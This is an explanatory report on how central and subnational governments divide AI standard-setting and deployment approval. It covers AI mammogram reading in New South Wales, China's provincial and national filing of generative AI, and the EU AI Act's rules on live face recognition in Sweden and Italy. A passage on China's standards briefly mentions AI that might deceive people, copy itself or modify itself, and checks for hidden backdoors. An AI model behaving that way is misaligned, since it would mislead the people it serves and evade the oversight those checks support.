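# Splitting AI standard-setting from deployment approval between central and subnational governments

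## What it means to split standards from approval

Governments that regulate AI often divide the work between two levels. A central body, usually a national regulator, writes the standard, a requirement or test that a system must meet before anyone considers a particular use of it. A subnational authority, such as a state or province, then decides whether its own hospitals, roads or welfare offices may use the system. Some countries have written this division into law. In others it grew out of older rules on medicine, transport or welfare that came to cover AI.

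Breast screening in New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, illustrates the split. Since late 2024 the state's public screening service, BreastScreen NSW, has used Lunit Insight MMG, a Korean program that reads mammograms. Two radiologists used to read each scan independently, and a third settled disagreements. On first-time screens the program now replaces one of the first two (Rough, 2026, *Mammogram-reading software to fill holes left by looming radiologist shortage*) and gives each mammogram a score for how worrying it looks. *New machine reading technology* (BreastScreen NSW, 2024) tells women that the national regulator has approved the software and that the service ran its own accuracy study before changing anything. At least one radiologist still reads every woman's images, but women cannot opt out of the software reading them too.

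### Five jobs

Controlling a program like this involves five jobs: assigning it a risk tier (the category that sets how strict the requirements are), writing the test, running the test, approving a particular use, and monitoring the program afterwards so that somebody can withdraw it if it fails. In New South Wales, several bodies share these jobs.

The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), Australia's national regulator of medicines and devices, assigns the tier. Under the rules in the TGA's *Regulatory changes for software based medical devices* (2024), software that itself diagnoses or screens for a disease falls into Class III if the disease can kill without urgent treatment. If the software only gives information to a specialist who then makes the diagnosis, it is Class IIb. So the tier depends partly on who the maker expects to read the output.

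The national government also sets the standard for devices. The TGA has no separate test for AI and assesses each device individually against general legal requirements. A second set of national requirements covers the screening service itself. States and territories deliver screening through accredited services, and Cancer Australia, the federal cancer agency, expects those services to follow the programme's National Accreditation Standards. State governments cannot change these standards alone. A national committee and then the Commonwealth's chief medical officer approved the material changes of 2021, according to the Australian Department of Health's *BreastScreen Australia National Accreditation Standards* (2023).

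Testing happens partly abroad. Over 85% of devices on the Australian market, excluding low-risk ones certified by their makers, rely on overseas certification, according to the TGA's *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025). New South Wales then did its own testing. Tracey O'Brien, who heads the state cancer institute that manages BreastScreen NSW, said the evidence behind the decision included a study of more than 2.6 million breast images from the service's clients, as reported in Information Age's *NSW Health rejects federal concern over Korean AI*.

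The state approved the use. It held a tender in 2019, signed a first contract in 2022, began with selected images from women aged 50 to 59, and later expanded the program to all first-time screeners.

Responsibility for monitoring is the least clear. The TGA can act against a faulty product, and software devices are among its 12 enforcement priorities for 2026 and 2027, according to the law firm Clayton Utz's *Healthcare software*. But the evidence of how a scan reader performs builds up in clinics. The NSW Government's *BreastScreen NSW expands machine reading to all women* reports that the program read more than 19,000 images and detected more than 130 cancers in its first year, and that about 500 fewer women, or 20%, would face a recall for further tests by the end of 2025. These figures come from the program's buyer, and they cannot include cancers that the program and the radiologist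 both missed and that surface a year or two later.

### Product approval and deployment approval

Two of these decisions, product approval and deployment approval, are easy to confuse. Product approval is permission to sell or release a system, whoever later uses it. Deployment approval is permission to use the system for a stated purpose in a stated place or service. Medicine separates them more sharply than most fields, because national regulators usually license devices while states or provinces oversee practitioners and run or fund the services. Australia mostly fits this pattern. The TGA treats clinical practice as outside its remit, but leaves it to two national bodies, a practitioner agency and a commission on health care quality. Health workers are still registered under state or territory law, and the states run the screening clinics.

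The TGA's approval of Lunit's program left BreastScreen NSW to decide how many radiologists would still read each scan, whose images would go through the software and whether a woman could refuse. Some of what it left open directly affects accuracy. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British study from March 2026, tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five National Health Service screening services. The system found 54.1% of the cancers, against 43.7% for the first human reader, and correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women, against 95.2%. The researchers then connected it to the live caseload at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. The new cases differed enough from the old ones that the system's threshold needed recalibrating. A good score on a national test set is therefore weak evidence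 about the right setting for a particular clinic, so somebody close to the clinic has to check it.

Product approval also limits what the lower authority can choose. In May 2026 Andrew Charlton, a federal assistant minister, asked publicly why New South Wales had not picked BRAIx, an Australian scan reader still in development. O'Brien replied that no Australian company had a TGA-approved product suitable for public screening. Victoria and South Australia are using BRAIx, but only in a trial.

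### How the centre binds the lower authority

Five terms describe how much freedom the lower level keeps.

- A *floor* is a central minimum that lower authorities may exceed but not go below. Under the US Clean Air Act, as Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, describes it, the federal environment agency sets national standards and each state writes its own plan to meet or beat them.
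- A *ceiling* is a central maximum that forbids lower authorities to be stricter. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, cites the US statute on medical devices, under which no state may set a requirement that differs from the federal one.
- *Pre-emption* is the displacement of state law by federal law. Vermont began requiring labels on genetically modified food, and within a month Congress and the president had replaced its rule with a weaker national one, as Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) recount in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*.
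- *Mutual recognition* is a rule that approval by one authority counts in the territory of others. Australia's acceptance of certificates from comparable overseas regulators works on this principle.
- A *backstop power* lets the central body correct, override or take back what a lower authority has approved. A US agency that has exempted a state from a federal requirement can generally cancel the exemption if the state breaks its conditions, writes Rubenstein, in *Federalism & Algorithms* (2025).

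Real statutes mix these arrangements. The device rule that Bullock cites is both a floor and a ceiling, so states can be neither looser nor stricter. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that Congress let states enforce the federal rules on nutrition labels but not change them. In 1967 Congress overrode state rules on car emissions and let only California apply for a waiver.

### The argument for splitting, and the argument against

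Expertise is the main reason to have central government test products. Fu and Phillips-Robins, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, point to the thousands of scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration and to the nuclear regulator's two on-site inspectors at every commercial plant. Most state agencies could not match either. The two authors think AI needs similar expertise for general-purpose models and for extreme risks such as help with biological weapons. They expect states to do better at overseeing AI in housing or insurance, because state regulators already know those markets. They suggest that a natural starting point is to divide the work between AI development and deployment. That division does not quite match the one between product approval and deployment approval. An AI mammogram reader, for example, is a finished product for one task, but it still needs a product test that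 few states could afford to repeat.

The case for leaving approval to subnational governments rests on local knowledge and consent. Hung, a law professor at City University of Hong Kong, argues that the harms of algorithms are often local even when the systems are global, and that Boston and Phoenix may reasonably expect different things of the same facial recognition tool. In Hung's model, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, would write the technical standards and states would build legal rules around them. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, argues on democratic grounds that local control of local matters gives more people the rules they want than a single national rule can. Local control also makes governments easier to hold accountable. If people in New South Wales dislike how their screening service uses Lunit's program, they can vote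 out the state government that chose it without waiting for the rest of Australia to agree.

Rubenstein, a constitutional lawyer at Washburn University in Kansas, argues that states can try different policies at the same time, so everyone learns faster than under one national rule. Australian states are doing this now in breast screening, with one AI program in routine use in New South Wales and another on trial in two other states. Rubenstein also gives the main reason for caution, which is that US states are less independent than this argument suggests. National interest groups coordinate much of what the states pass, and policy often divides more by party than by state.

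The first objection is uneven protection. Rubenstein writes that states with more money and technical staff can supervise AI well, while people elsewhere may be left more exposed. Terms differ even between Australian states that share the same national standards. Women in South Australia can decline to take part in the AI trial, according to BreastScreen SA, while women in New South Wales have no such choice. Part of that gap exists because South Australia is running a trial and New South Wales a routine service, so it may close when the trial ends. The national programme's review, the Australian Department of Health's *BreastScreen Australia Review Final Report* (2026), nonetheless lists national consistency and the adoption of AI among the critical challenges.

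Companies object most strongly to the cost. A firm selling in many states has to satisfy each of them, and Rubenstein accepts that this burden falls most heavily on start-ups and may favour large companies. He cites a law firm's account of an insurer that dropped an AI underwriting tool because it was unwilling to deal with three states' conflicting requirements. That is one anecdote, but the mechanism is plausible. Some of the duplication is useful, however. When BreastScreen NSW tests a nationally approved program on its own patients, it does the kind of local check that the British study found necessary. A single national approver can also have drawbacks. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that critics accuse both the Food and Drug Administration and the nuclear regulator of holding back useful technology for too little gain in safety.

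The hardest objection to answer concerns responsibility. Australian device law places its duties on manufacturers and on sponsors, the companies or people legally responsible for supplying a device in Australia. In the TGA's consultation, people in the industry and in clinics worried that this leaves it unclear who is responsible when a deployed system does something unlawful, especially if whoever deployed it did not know what it was producing. The TGA agreed that the wording needs further review. It also heard that some users check a system's output less carefully after a short trial period. Neither level of government is well placed to catch such a lapse, because it happens in a clinic, where the TGA does not regulate practice, and involves a product that the clinic may never have tested.

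### Three models, and the limits constitutions set

Rubenstein describes three models for how the US federal government and the states could divide AI governance. In *AI federalism by default*, which he thinks is the most likely course for the foreseeable future, Congress does little, each state fills the gaps in its own way, and courts settle the conflicts. In *AI federalism by design*, Congress decides who does what. It might pre-empt state law in some areas, or set up joint programmes that pay states to carry out federal standards. Rubenstein suggests, for instance, that Congress could fund states on condition that they adopt NIST's framework for managing AI risk, or could coordinate the states' regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials in which an authority waives some rules for a limited time. *Dynamic AI federalism*, the model he favours, mixes the first two and keeps the division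 permanently open to change. If one level does too little, the other can step in, and friction between them pushes both toward workable compromises.

A planned split between standards and approval belongs to the second model, but Bullock doubts that anyone can plan it well in advance. He argues that nobody could have said who should regulate airport noise a few years after the invention of the aeroplane, because modern airports did not exist. Authority over electricity began moving from cities to states in 1907, and in 1935 Congress took over interstate wholesale sales. Bullock would have Congress pre-empt narrow, well-understood kinds of state law as problems appear. Rubenstein gives similar advice, though Bullock would ideally give authority over the development of the most advanced models mainly to the federal government.

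Governments cannot always choose freely among these models. The US Supreme Court held in 1997 that Congress could not make local police run background checks on gun buyers, because the federal government may not compel states to administer a federal programme. Congress therefore cannot write an AI test and order the states to apply it. It can offer them money to do so, on conditions that are clear, related to the purpose of the grant and not coercive. It can also use conditional pre-emption, under which a state either runs the programme to federal standards or has its own law overridden and leaves the job to the federal government. Since a 2018 ruling on sports betting, Congress also cannot simply forbid states to legislate without regulating private conduct itself, which is one reason proposals to freeze state AI laws have raised constitutional doubts. A unitary state such as China has no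 equivalent barrier, and its central government can assign tasks to the provinces directly.

The seven cases are ordered from divisions written into law to places where local authorities approve or run AI without a binding central test. The first is China, which has national filing rules and provincial registration. The second is the European Union, which is not a country but has the same structure, with the Union as the central level and the member states giving approval. The third is driverless vehicles in Germany, Japan and the United States, and the fourth is the wider American contest between federal rules for AI models and state laws on their use. The fifth and sixth are Utah's approval of AI prescription renewals and Canadian provinces' approval of AI note-taking tools. The last is India, whose states run welfare algorithms with no national approval test.

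## China: national filing rules, provincial registration of AI applications

The national and provincial offices of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), share control over chatbots, image generators and other generative AI offered to the public. The legal basis is the CAC's interim measures, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), which took effect in August 2023 and cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt. Article 17 requires a safety assessment and a filing with the regulator for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, that means nearly every public-facing product, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by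 the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, who interviewed Chinese lawyers in spring 2024.

A company that has built its own model goes through *filing*, in which the provincial office reviews the submission and then the national office reviews it too. An application that only calls a model that has already been filed goes through *registration*, which the provincial office handles. The CAC's latest notice of approved services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), sets out the same division.

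According to Sabio's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, a company generally needs to file if it fine-tunes or distils a model, or runs an open-source model on its own servers for the public. A company that puts its own interface, prompts or workflow around an unchanged filed model can usually register instead. Sabio writes for AppInChina, a firm that sells help with both procedures.

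### What the national test contains

Both routes draw on the same national test. Technical Committee 260, the body that writes China's cybersecurity standards, released the first version, TC260-003, in February 2024. The current version, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, translated the first as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) and the second as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

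The main pass marks are the same in both versions.

| Part of the test | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions likely to draw out harmful content | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |
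| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

Under the 2025 standard, people and software each check a sample of 1,000 of a model's answers, and at least 90% must pass each check. The sampling requirements for training data now apply separately to text, images, audio and video. A company must also reject any data source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the official term for undesirable material.

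The company writes its own test questions. It needs at least 2,000, including at least 50 on each of 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums account for 1,130 questions, and the company decides how to distribute the rest. Two models that both score 90% may therefore have faced tests of quite different difficulty. Under TC260-003, the company could also run the assessment itself or hire someone to do it, and if it fell short on a requirement, it could explain why and set out a plan to comply. Without an official test afterwards, this would be self-attestation, in which a vendor's own statement that it meets a requirement is accepted without independent checking.

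GB/T 45654-2025 is formally only a recommended standard, as the "T" in its number indicates (Tech Jacks Solutions, *TC260 National AI Standards*). Its main text sets the 90% pass mark for answers, but the sample sizes and the marks for refusals are now in an appendix of reference methods. In practice, companies have little choice but to follow the standard. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026), which compares the Chinese and British registers, describes it as the de facto benchmark for filing a large model. CSET, however, doubts how far regulators can enforce the stricter measures, given how fast Chinese companies release new models.

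The 2025 standard omits a passage in the 2024 text, TC260-003, that told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in making malware or biological and chemical weapons. TC260-003 set no test or pass mark for any of these. The 2025 standard also omits the rule that a service built on someone else's model must use a filed one, though the registration route still depends on that condition. The new standard adds regular checks for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and requirements for models that run on phones and other devices.

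The test covers political content as well as safety. Its first group contains eight risks classed as violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image and threats to national unity, along with terrorism, pornography and false information. At 50 questions each, these eight risks account for at least 400 questions in the question bank. A model cannot pass by refusing all political questions, because the questions it must answer include ones on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs".

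This limits what anyone can conclude from the pass mark. A score of 90% allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, and the score does not distinguish insults to a national hero from dangerous medical advice. Gross scientific error and unhelpful answers are the last two of the 31 risks, with a minimum of 20 questions each, and the standard ties them mainly to sensitive services such as medical information. So the 90% mark cannot be compared with the detection rate of a mammogram reader in New South Wales, or used to rank China as stricter or laxer than another country. It is easier to compare who writes the test, who runs it and who can refuse approval.

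### Filing a model: Apple Intelligence

Apple's AI features for phones sold in China went through filing, the longer route. On 15 July 2026 the CAC announced that Apple Intelligence and six other services that run on phones, from Huawei, OPPO, vivo, Xiaomi, Samsung and ZTE, had completed filing, according to Xinhua's *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The applicant was an Apple subsidiary in Shanghai, and the filing number begins with the city's name, according to a news digest on the portal Sina, *苹果Apple智能完成备案* (2026). Companies apply through the office where they are based, so Apple's application would have started in Shanghai. The Shanghai office had published its own filing procedure on 30 April 2024, according to Mok's *Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024).

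A guide from a city further south, the Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out what an applicant there does:

1. The company notifies the provincial office and collects the filing form.
2. It prepares the documents according to the form and the assessment criteria.
3. It assesses the model internally, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
4. It gives the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
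5. The provincial office checks the documents and runs its own safety test. If the model fails, the company changes the documents or the model in line with the office's comments and applies again. If it passes, the office sends the application to the national CAC.
6. The national CAC reviews the documents a second time and carries out its own technical review. It then issues a filing number or sends the company back to the start.

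The documents include the safety assessment report, user agreement, privacy policy, rules for people labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions. Under the national standard, the keyword list should hold at least 10,000 entries, and the company should update it every week.

The office also receives two kinds of test account, one with the company's content filters on and one with them off. It needs the unfiltered account because the 90% mark applies to the model's output before filtering. With both accounts, an official can tell whether acceptable answers come from the model itself or depend on the filters.

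Officials do not publish the questions they ask. The lawyers and other insiders Bit Wise spoke to agreed that politically and legally sensitive content came first, and some said that the CAC had hired outside agencies to do the testing. They also described several rounds of testing and fine-tuning before the regulator was satisfied. Repeated testing makes it easier to pass, since a borderline model may get through on a later attempt by luck.

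For a service that runs on a phone, the 2025 standard also requires a security module on the device that screens the model's output against a keyword list, keeps safety logs, and updates the list when the phone is online. Regulators cannot monitor output that never leaves the phone, so the module does part of the monitoring.

The best available figure for how long filing takes comes from Beijing, where officials said at a February 2026 press conference that they had cut the average to two months. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reported the figure and credited one-on-one guidance for applicants. The officials were promoting their own service, and an average over successful filings would leave out companies still trying to complete one. Approval also covers a particular product. In November 2026, for example, Apple completed a further filing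 step for tablets and laptops, according to the business news outlet Yicai in *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

### Registering an application: a hospital's wellbeing app

Jiangsu Province Hospital, in eastern China, used the shorter process for PressGuard, a wellbeing app. Sabio includes PressGuard among the applications it highlights from the official list for May and June 2026. The list also includes the assistant for Beijing's citizen hotline, customer service for the ride-hailing company Didi, and a financial adviser from an asset manager.

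An applicant like the hospital first has to show that the underlying model has completed filing. Sabio recommends checking the exact model name, version and filing number, since a well-known brand may cover several models, some of which may not be on the list. The applicant then describes the app, its users and the path their data takes, and submits its contract with the model's provider, privacy policy, content filters, complaint procedure and working test accounts. According to the Guangzhou guide, it does not need to submit a safety assessment report, unlike a company filing its own model. It still has to submit test questions, and Sabio also lists test results among the usual documents.

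The provincial office may test the app and ask for changes. If it accepts the application, it issues an "online launch number", and the provider must display the number and the model's name prominently in the app or on its product page. No national rule sets a deadline. Sabio tells clients to allow several weeks to several months, including their own preparation.

Sources differ on whether registration ends at the local office or goes on to the national CAC. The Guangzhou guide gives the same six steps for filing and registration, which would send registrations to the national CAC. The CAC's notice, which is more recent and comes from the higher authority, assigns registration to local offices, and Sabio describes it the same way. The guide probably merged two procedures that differ at the last stage.

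Registration gives a province more authority than filing does, but less than New South Wales has over how its own clinics read mammograms. A Chinese provincial office decides whether a company based there may offer an app to the public nationwide, which is closer to product approval than to deployment approval. Registration does not determine whether a particular hospital should rely on the app, because regulated sectors such as health care and finance may require separate approvals.

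### How many services, and where

Both national filings and provincial registrations have risen quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives totals of 302 filed services and 105 registered applications at the end of 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 a year later. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* records another 48 filings and 46 registrations in January and February 2026.

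| Date | Filed services | Registered applications | Registered share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 | 26% |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 | 37% |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 | 38% |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 | 38% |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | 40% |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | 43% |

Registrations have outnumbered new filings since July 2026. In September and October, local offices registered 224 applications while 133 services completed filing. As more companies build on existing models instead of training their own, provincial offices alone make a growing share of the decisions.

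The CAC's notice gives no totals by province, but local figures show that the approved services are concentrated in a few places. Beijing had 319 filed services on 24 September 2026 (Beijing Daily, *北京市新增22款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务*, 2026), more than a quarter of the national total. Guangdong, the southern province that includes Shenzhen and Guangzhou, had 195, up from 8 in 2023 (Yangcheng Evening News, *三年增长23倍！一图看懂广东备案大模型"加速度"*, 2026).

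The gap between Beijing and Guangdong is wider for registrations than for filings, where Beijing leads by about 1.6 to 1. Beijing already had 147 registered applications in January 2026, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). That is at least three times Guangdong's 47 in April, a figure from a Yicai headline listed beside *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Beijing added 106 more in a single notice that November. Beijing's office may be quicker or more willing to register applications. Beijing may also have more companies building on other firms' models, or Guangdong's companies may more often train their own.

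### Registration or licence?

Scholars disagree about whether filing, the longer route, is a formality or in effect a licence. Some of the confusion arises because many English-language writers translate *bei'an*, the Chinese word for filing, as "registration".

Bit Wise quotes two leading scholars of Chinese AI policy who disagree about whether registration works like licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reports lawyers' observations that many AI firms now only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices, without obtaining a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators began to treat the procedure "more like a licensing regime" by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. If Zhang is right, the government mostly collects information about models, whereas Sheehan's account implies that it can decide which ones the public may use.

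The wording of the law favours Zhang. Article 17 of the interim measures refers to a 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms, under which a company files its details within ten working days of starting the service. Because this filing happens after launch, it cannot be a condition of launch. The older filing system still exists and is largely a formality, according to Bit Wise's sources.

Practice supports Sheehan's view. The CAC added the large-model filing to the older one, and the new filing involves test accounts, official testing before launch and repeated rounds of correction. Bit Wise concludes that regulators can keep a product offline if they dislike how it behaves. The official Guangzhou guide supports this, since companies receive a filing number only after both levels have approved. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may adapt by selling to businesses instead of the public,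 or by launching abroad first while they wait.

The procedure can look like mere registration from outside, partly because nobody formally fails. A company whose model falls short adjusts it and tries again, and the government publishes only the successes. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in China in May 2024, of which about 45% had completed filing. The regulator had not necessarily rejected the rest, since research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to offer them to the public.

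According to Sabio, the CAC's 2026 campaign against irregularities in AI applications targets providers that launched without filing or registration. By July its first phase had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), but that total includes other violations, so it is not a count of providers that skipped filing or registration. Private companies also restrict access. In July 2023 a leading app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps, telling developers that they lacked the licences needed to operate in China (Xie and Zhao, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, 2023). The notice mentioned a permit from the industry ministry, not the CAC, so the episode is better evidence of how app stores react to official rules than of how filing works.

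On balance, filing works as a licence for a company that wants to offer its own model to the public. The shorter registration route is harder to classify. It still involves a review, possible testing and a number that the provider must display, but the office relies on the model's earlier approval and asks for less. The CAC may have intended this lighter review. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the regulator could not keep up with filings and was considering thorough checks for high-risk models only. In August of that year the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline filing and lower its cost to companies. Registration similarly reduces the burden, but it sorts services by whether they use a filed model and not by how much harm they could do, so a hospital's app and a music app can take the same route.

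### Do provincial offices differ?

Sabio writes that registration has no uniform national checklist and that each office controls its own forms, evidence and testing. Some offices ask for preliminary information or a test before they accept a full application. Local offices also decide some questions of scope. An app that feeds its own documents to an unchanged model may qualify for registration, but Sabio advises checking with the local office first. The local office's interpretation can also determine whether a service sold only to other businesses counts as "public".

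There is much less evidence that some provinces apply stricter standards than others. Bit Wise reported conflicting accounts of how provincial offices handled filings in 2024. Some sources said the offices tested models themselves, while others said they only passed documents to the national CAC. Practice may have differed by province, though Bit Wise calls this speculation. Guangzhou's guide shows that at least one provincial office tests models. Beijing's two-month average reflects speed rather than leniency, and without comparable figures from other provinces, it does not show that Beijing is faster than they are.

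The public lists of registered AI applications omit refusals, so a province with few registrations could be strict, slow or short of applicants. To tell which, a researcher would need to know how many companies applied in each province, how many times each one tried and what changes the provincial office requested.

Any difference in strictness between provinces would matter more for registration than for filing. The national CAC reviews every filing again, so a lenient provincial office can let a weak model through only if the national reviewers also miss the problem. A registered application gets no routine second review. The central government controls it through the filed model underneath, the national standard and enforcement after launch. A company with offices in two provinces might also be able to apply in the easier one, although Sabio advises first settling which company will run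 the product and then consulting the office responsible for it.

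## The European Union: common risk tiers, national approval

China's national regulator reviews every model filing itself, whereas the European Union leaves most enforcement of its AI Act to its member states. The Act, in force since August 2024, applies in all 27 countries, and their governments have little say over the risk tiers or the requirements attached to them. Their clearest choice is whether to let police use live face recognition in public places, which the Act otherwise bans.

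### Four tiers, and tests that are still being written

The Act sorts AI mainly by what a system is for. *EU AI Act prohibited practices* sets out the four tiers as they stand after this year's amendment.

- **Prohibited.** Ten practices, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. They include social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, making realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.
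- **High-risk.** Systems for listed uses such as hiring, education, policing and migration, and AI safety components in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices.
- **Transparency duties.** Systems such as chatbots and deepfake generators, whose makers or users must disclose that AI is involved.
- **The rest.** Most AI, with little more than a duty to support staff in understanding it.

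Companies have some influence over which tier their systems fall into. A provider (the Act's word for whoever develops a system or sells it under its own name) may conclude that its system poses no significant risk, even though it serves a listed use. The provider must then document that assessment and register the system, and national authorities can ask to see the documentation.

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems cover matters such as accuracy, robustness and bias, but they set no pass mark like the 90% in China's standard. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are responsible for the detailed tests. A provider that follows one of their standards can gain a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities presume it meets the matching legal requirement. The European Commission, the Union's executive, must first review the standard and have a reference to it published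 in the Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

The standards are late. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to deliver them by the end of 2026, including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Several members of the technical committee warned that the shortcut could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. A standard on quality management, EN 18286, followed in July 2026 and took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how a company organises its work. Providers still need other standards for measuring a system's errors, and somebody has to decide how many errors are acceptable.

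Legislators responded by postponing the duties. The amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), gives the late standards and the late appointment of national authorities as the reasons.

| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring or policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

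Even then, a type of system already lawfully on the market can stay there without new certification until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply even if their design doesn't change, and the original Act gave them until August 2030. The Act mostly leaves AI in cars to the laws on those products, and since the Omnibus it does the same for AI in machinery. Germany therefore approves operating areas for driverless vehicles under a separate law.

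### Live face recognition: a ban that states may partly lift

Article 5 of the Act, reproduced in RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices*, bans police from using live face recognition in publicly accessible places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

1. Searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people.
2. Preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack.
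3. Finding or identifying a suspect or offender in a case involving one of the serious crimes in an annex to the Act, if national law punishes that crime with a maximum of at least four years in prison.

According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies only to systems that identify people remotely, in real time, in a publicly accessible space and for law enforcement. Searching recorded footage after a crime, for instance, generally falls under the high-risk rules instead.

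The ban is complete unless a country passes its own law allowing one or more of the three exceptions. That law must specify which purposes it allows, for which crimes, and who approves each use. The country must send these rules to the Commission within 30 days of adopting them, and they can be stricter than the Act but not looser.

The Act also requires a court, or an independent authority whose decision is binding, to approve each use. This is a very strict form of deployment approval. BreastScreen NSW approved its scan reader once for a whole group of patients, whereas a European police force needs approval for each new search.

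### One request in Sweden

Sweden's law, *Lag om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid för brottsbekämpande ändamål* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026), took effect on 1 July 2026. In August, local radio reported that live face recognition would be in use in Malmö by the autumn (Gräsberg, 2026, *Då införs AI-ansiktsigenkänning i realtid*). Suppose police there are looking for a murder suspect.

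1. Before using the system for the first time, the police assess its effects on fundamental rights. The Act also requires them to register it in an EU database.
2. They check that the case qualifies. They need reasonable grounds to suspect the person of a listed crime that can bring four years in prison or more. The search must also be absolutely necessary, and the reasons for it must outweigh the intrusion.
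3. A prosecutor applies to a court, because this is a criminal investigation. If the police wanted to prevent a crime or find someone already sentenced, they would apply to a prosecutor, who would decide.
4. The court rules quickly, on written papers. A permit names the person, the purpose, the period and the area, and gives reasons. It can last no more than a month.
5. The cameras compare passing faces with the suspect's. The police cannot act on a match alone. Two trained people must each confirm it separately, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's account of the Commission's guidelines.
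6. If the grounds for the search disappear, the prosecutor must cancel the permit immediately.
7. The police report the use to Sweden's data protection authority, as the accompanying ordinance requires (Svensk författningssamling's *Förordning om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid för brottsbekämpande ändamål* (2026)).
8. The prosecutor tells the person whom the system found why, when and where the police used it, once this would no longer harm the investigation. If secrecy still prevents this 18 months after the search ended, the prosecutor makes a final decision and may never tell them.

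In an emergency, the police can start a search before getting approval, but they must record their reasons and apply for approval within 24 hours. If the court refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data. A prosecutor or court still rules on whether the search was justified, even if it has already ended. According to the European Commission's *Recital 35*, this route is meant for cases where getting approval beforehand is "effectively and objectively impossible". The recital also exempts from deletion any footage that the police lawfully obtained under another law.

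When Swedish courts consider secret wiretaps, public representatives speak for the privacy interests of the people affected. The face recognition law excludes these representatives from its hearings, so the court hears mainly one side.

A permit also does not have to address accuracy. A court weighs the seriousness of the crime against the intrusion, but it does not have to consider how often the system identifies the wrong person. The high-risk requirements cover accuracy, but they do not start until December 2027. For now, European police can get permission to search with a system that has never had to pass the Act's product checks, which makes the human confirmation in step 5 more important.

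### Sweden, Italy and Denmark

Sweden allows searches under all three headings but narrows two of them. The Act permits searches for any missing person, while Swedish police must also suspect that the person is a victim of crime. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Act's rule limiting a search to one named target has an exception for terrorist threats, but a Swedish permit always names a particular person, even for those threats.

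Italy met more resistance. In July 2026, while parliament was considering a draft decree, a Commission spokesperson said that using AI to track people's daily movements through public spaces was clearly banned, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026). Government sources replied that Italy would keep following EU law, and a parliamentary committee postponed its vote. *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale* (Magenta, 2026) presented the Commission's position as a warning to Italy. Days later the committee backed the decree and said that the "competent magistrate" should authorise live use. Opposition members had walked out before the vote (Cinelli, 2026, *IA, riconoscimento facciale, la Camera*). By 1 October Italy had switched on real-time facial recognition (McConvey, 2026, *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*).

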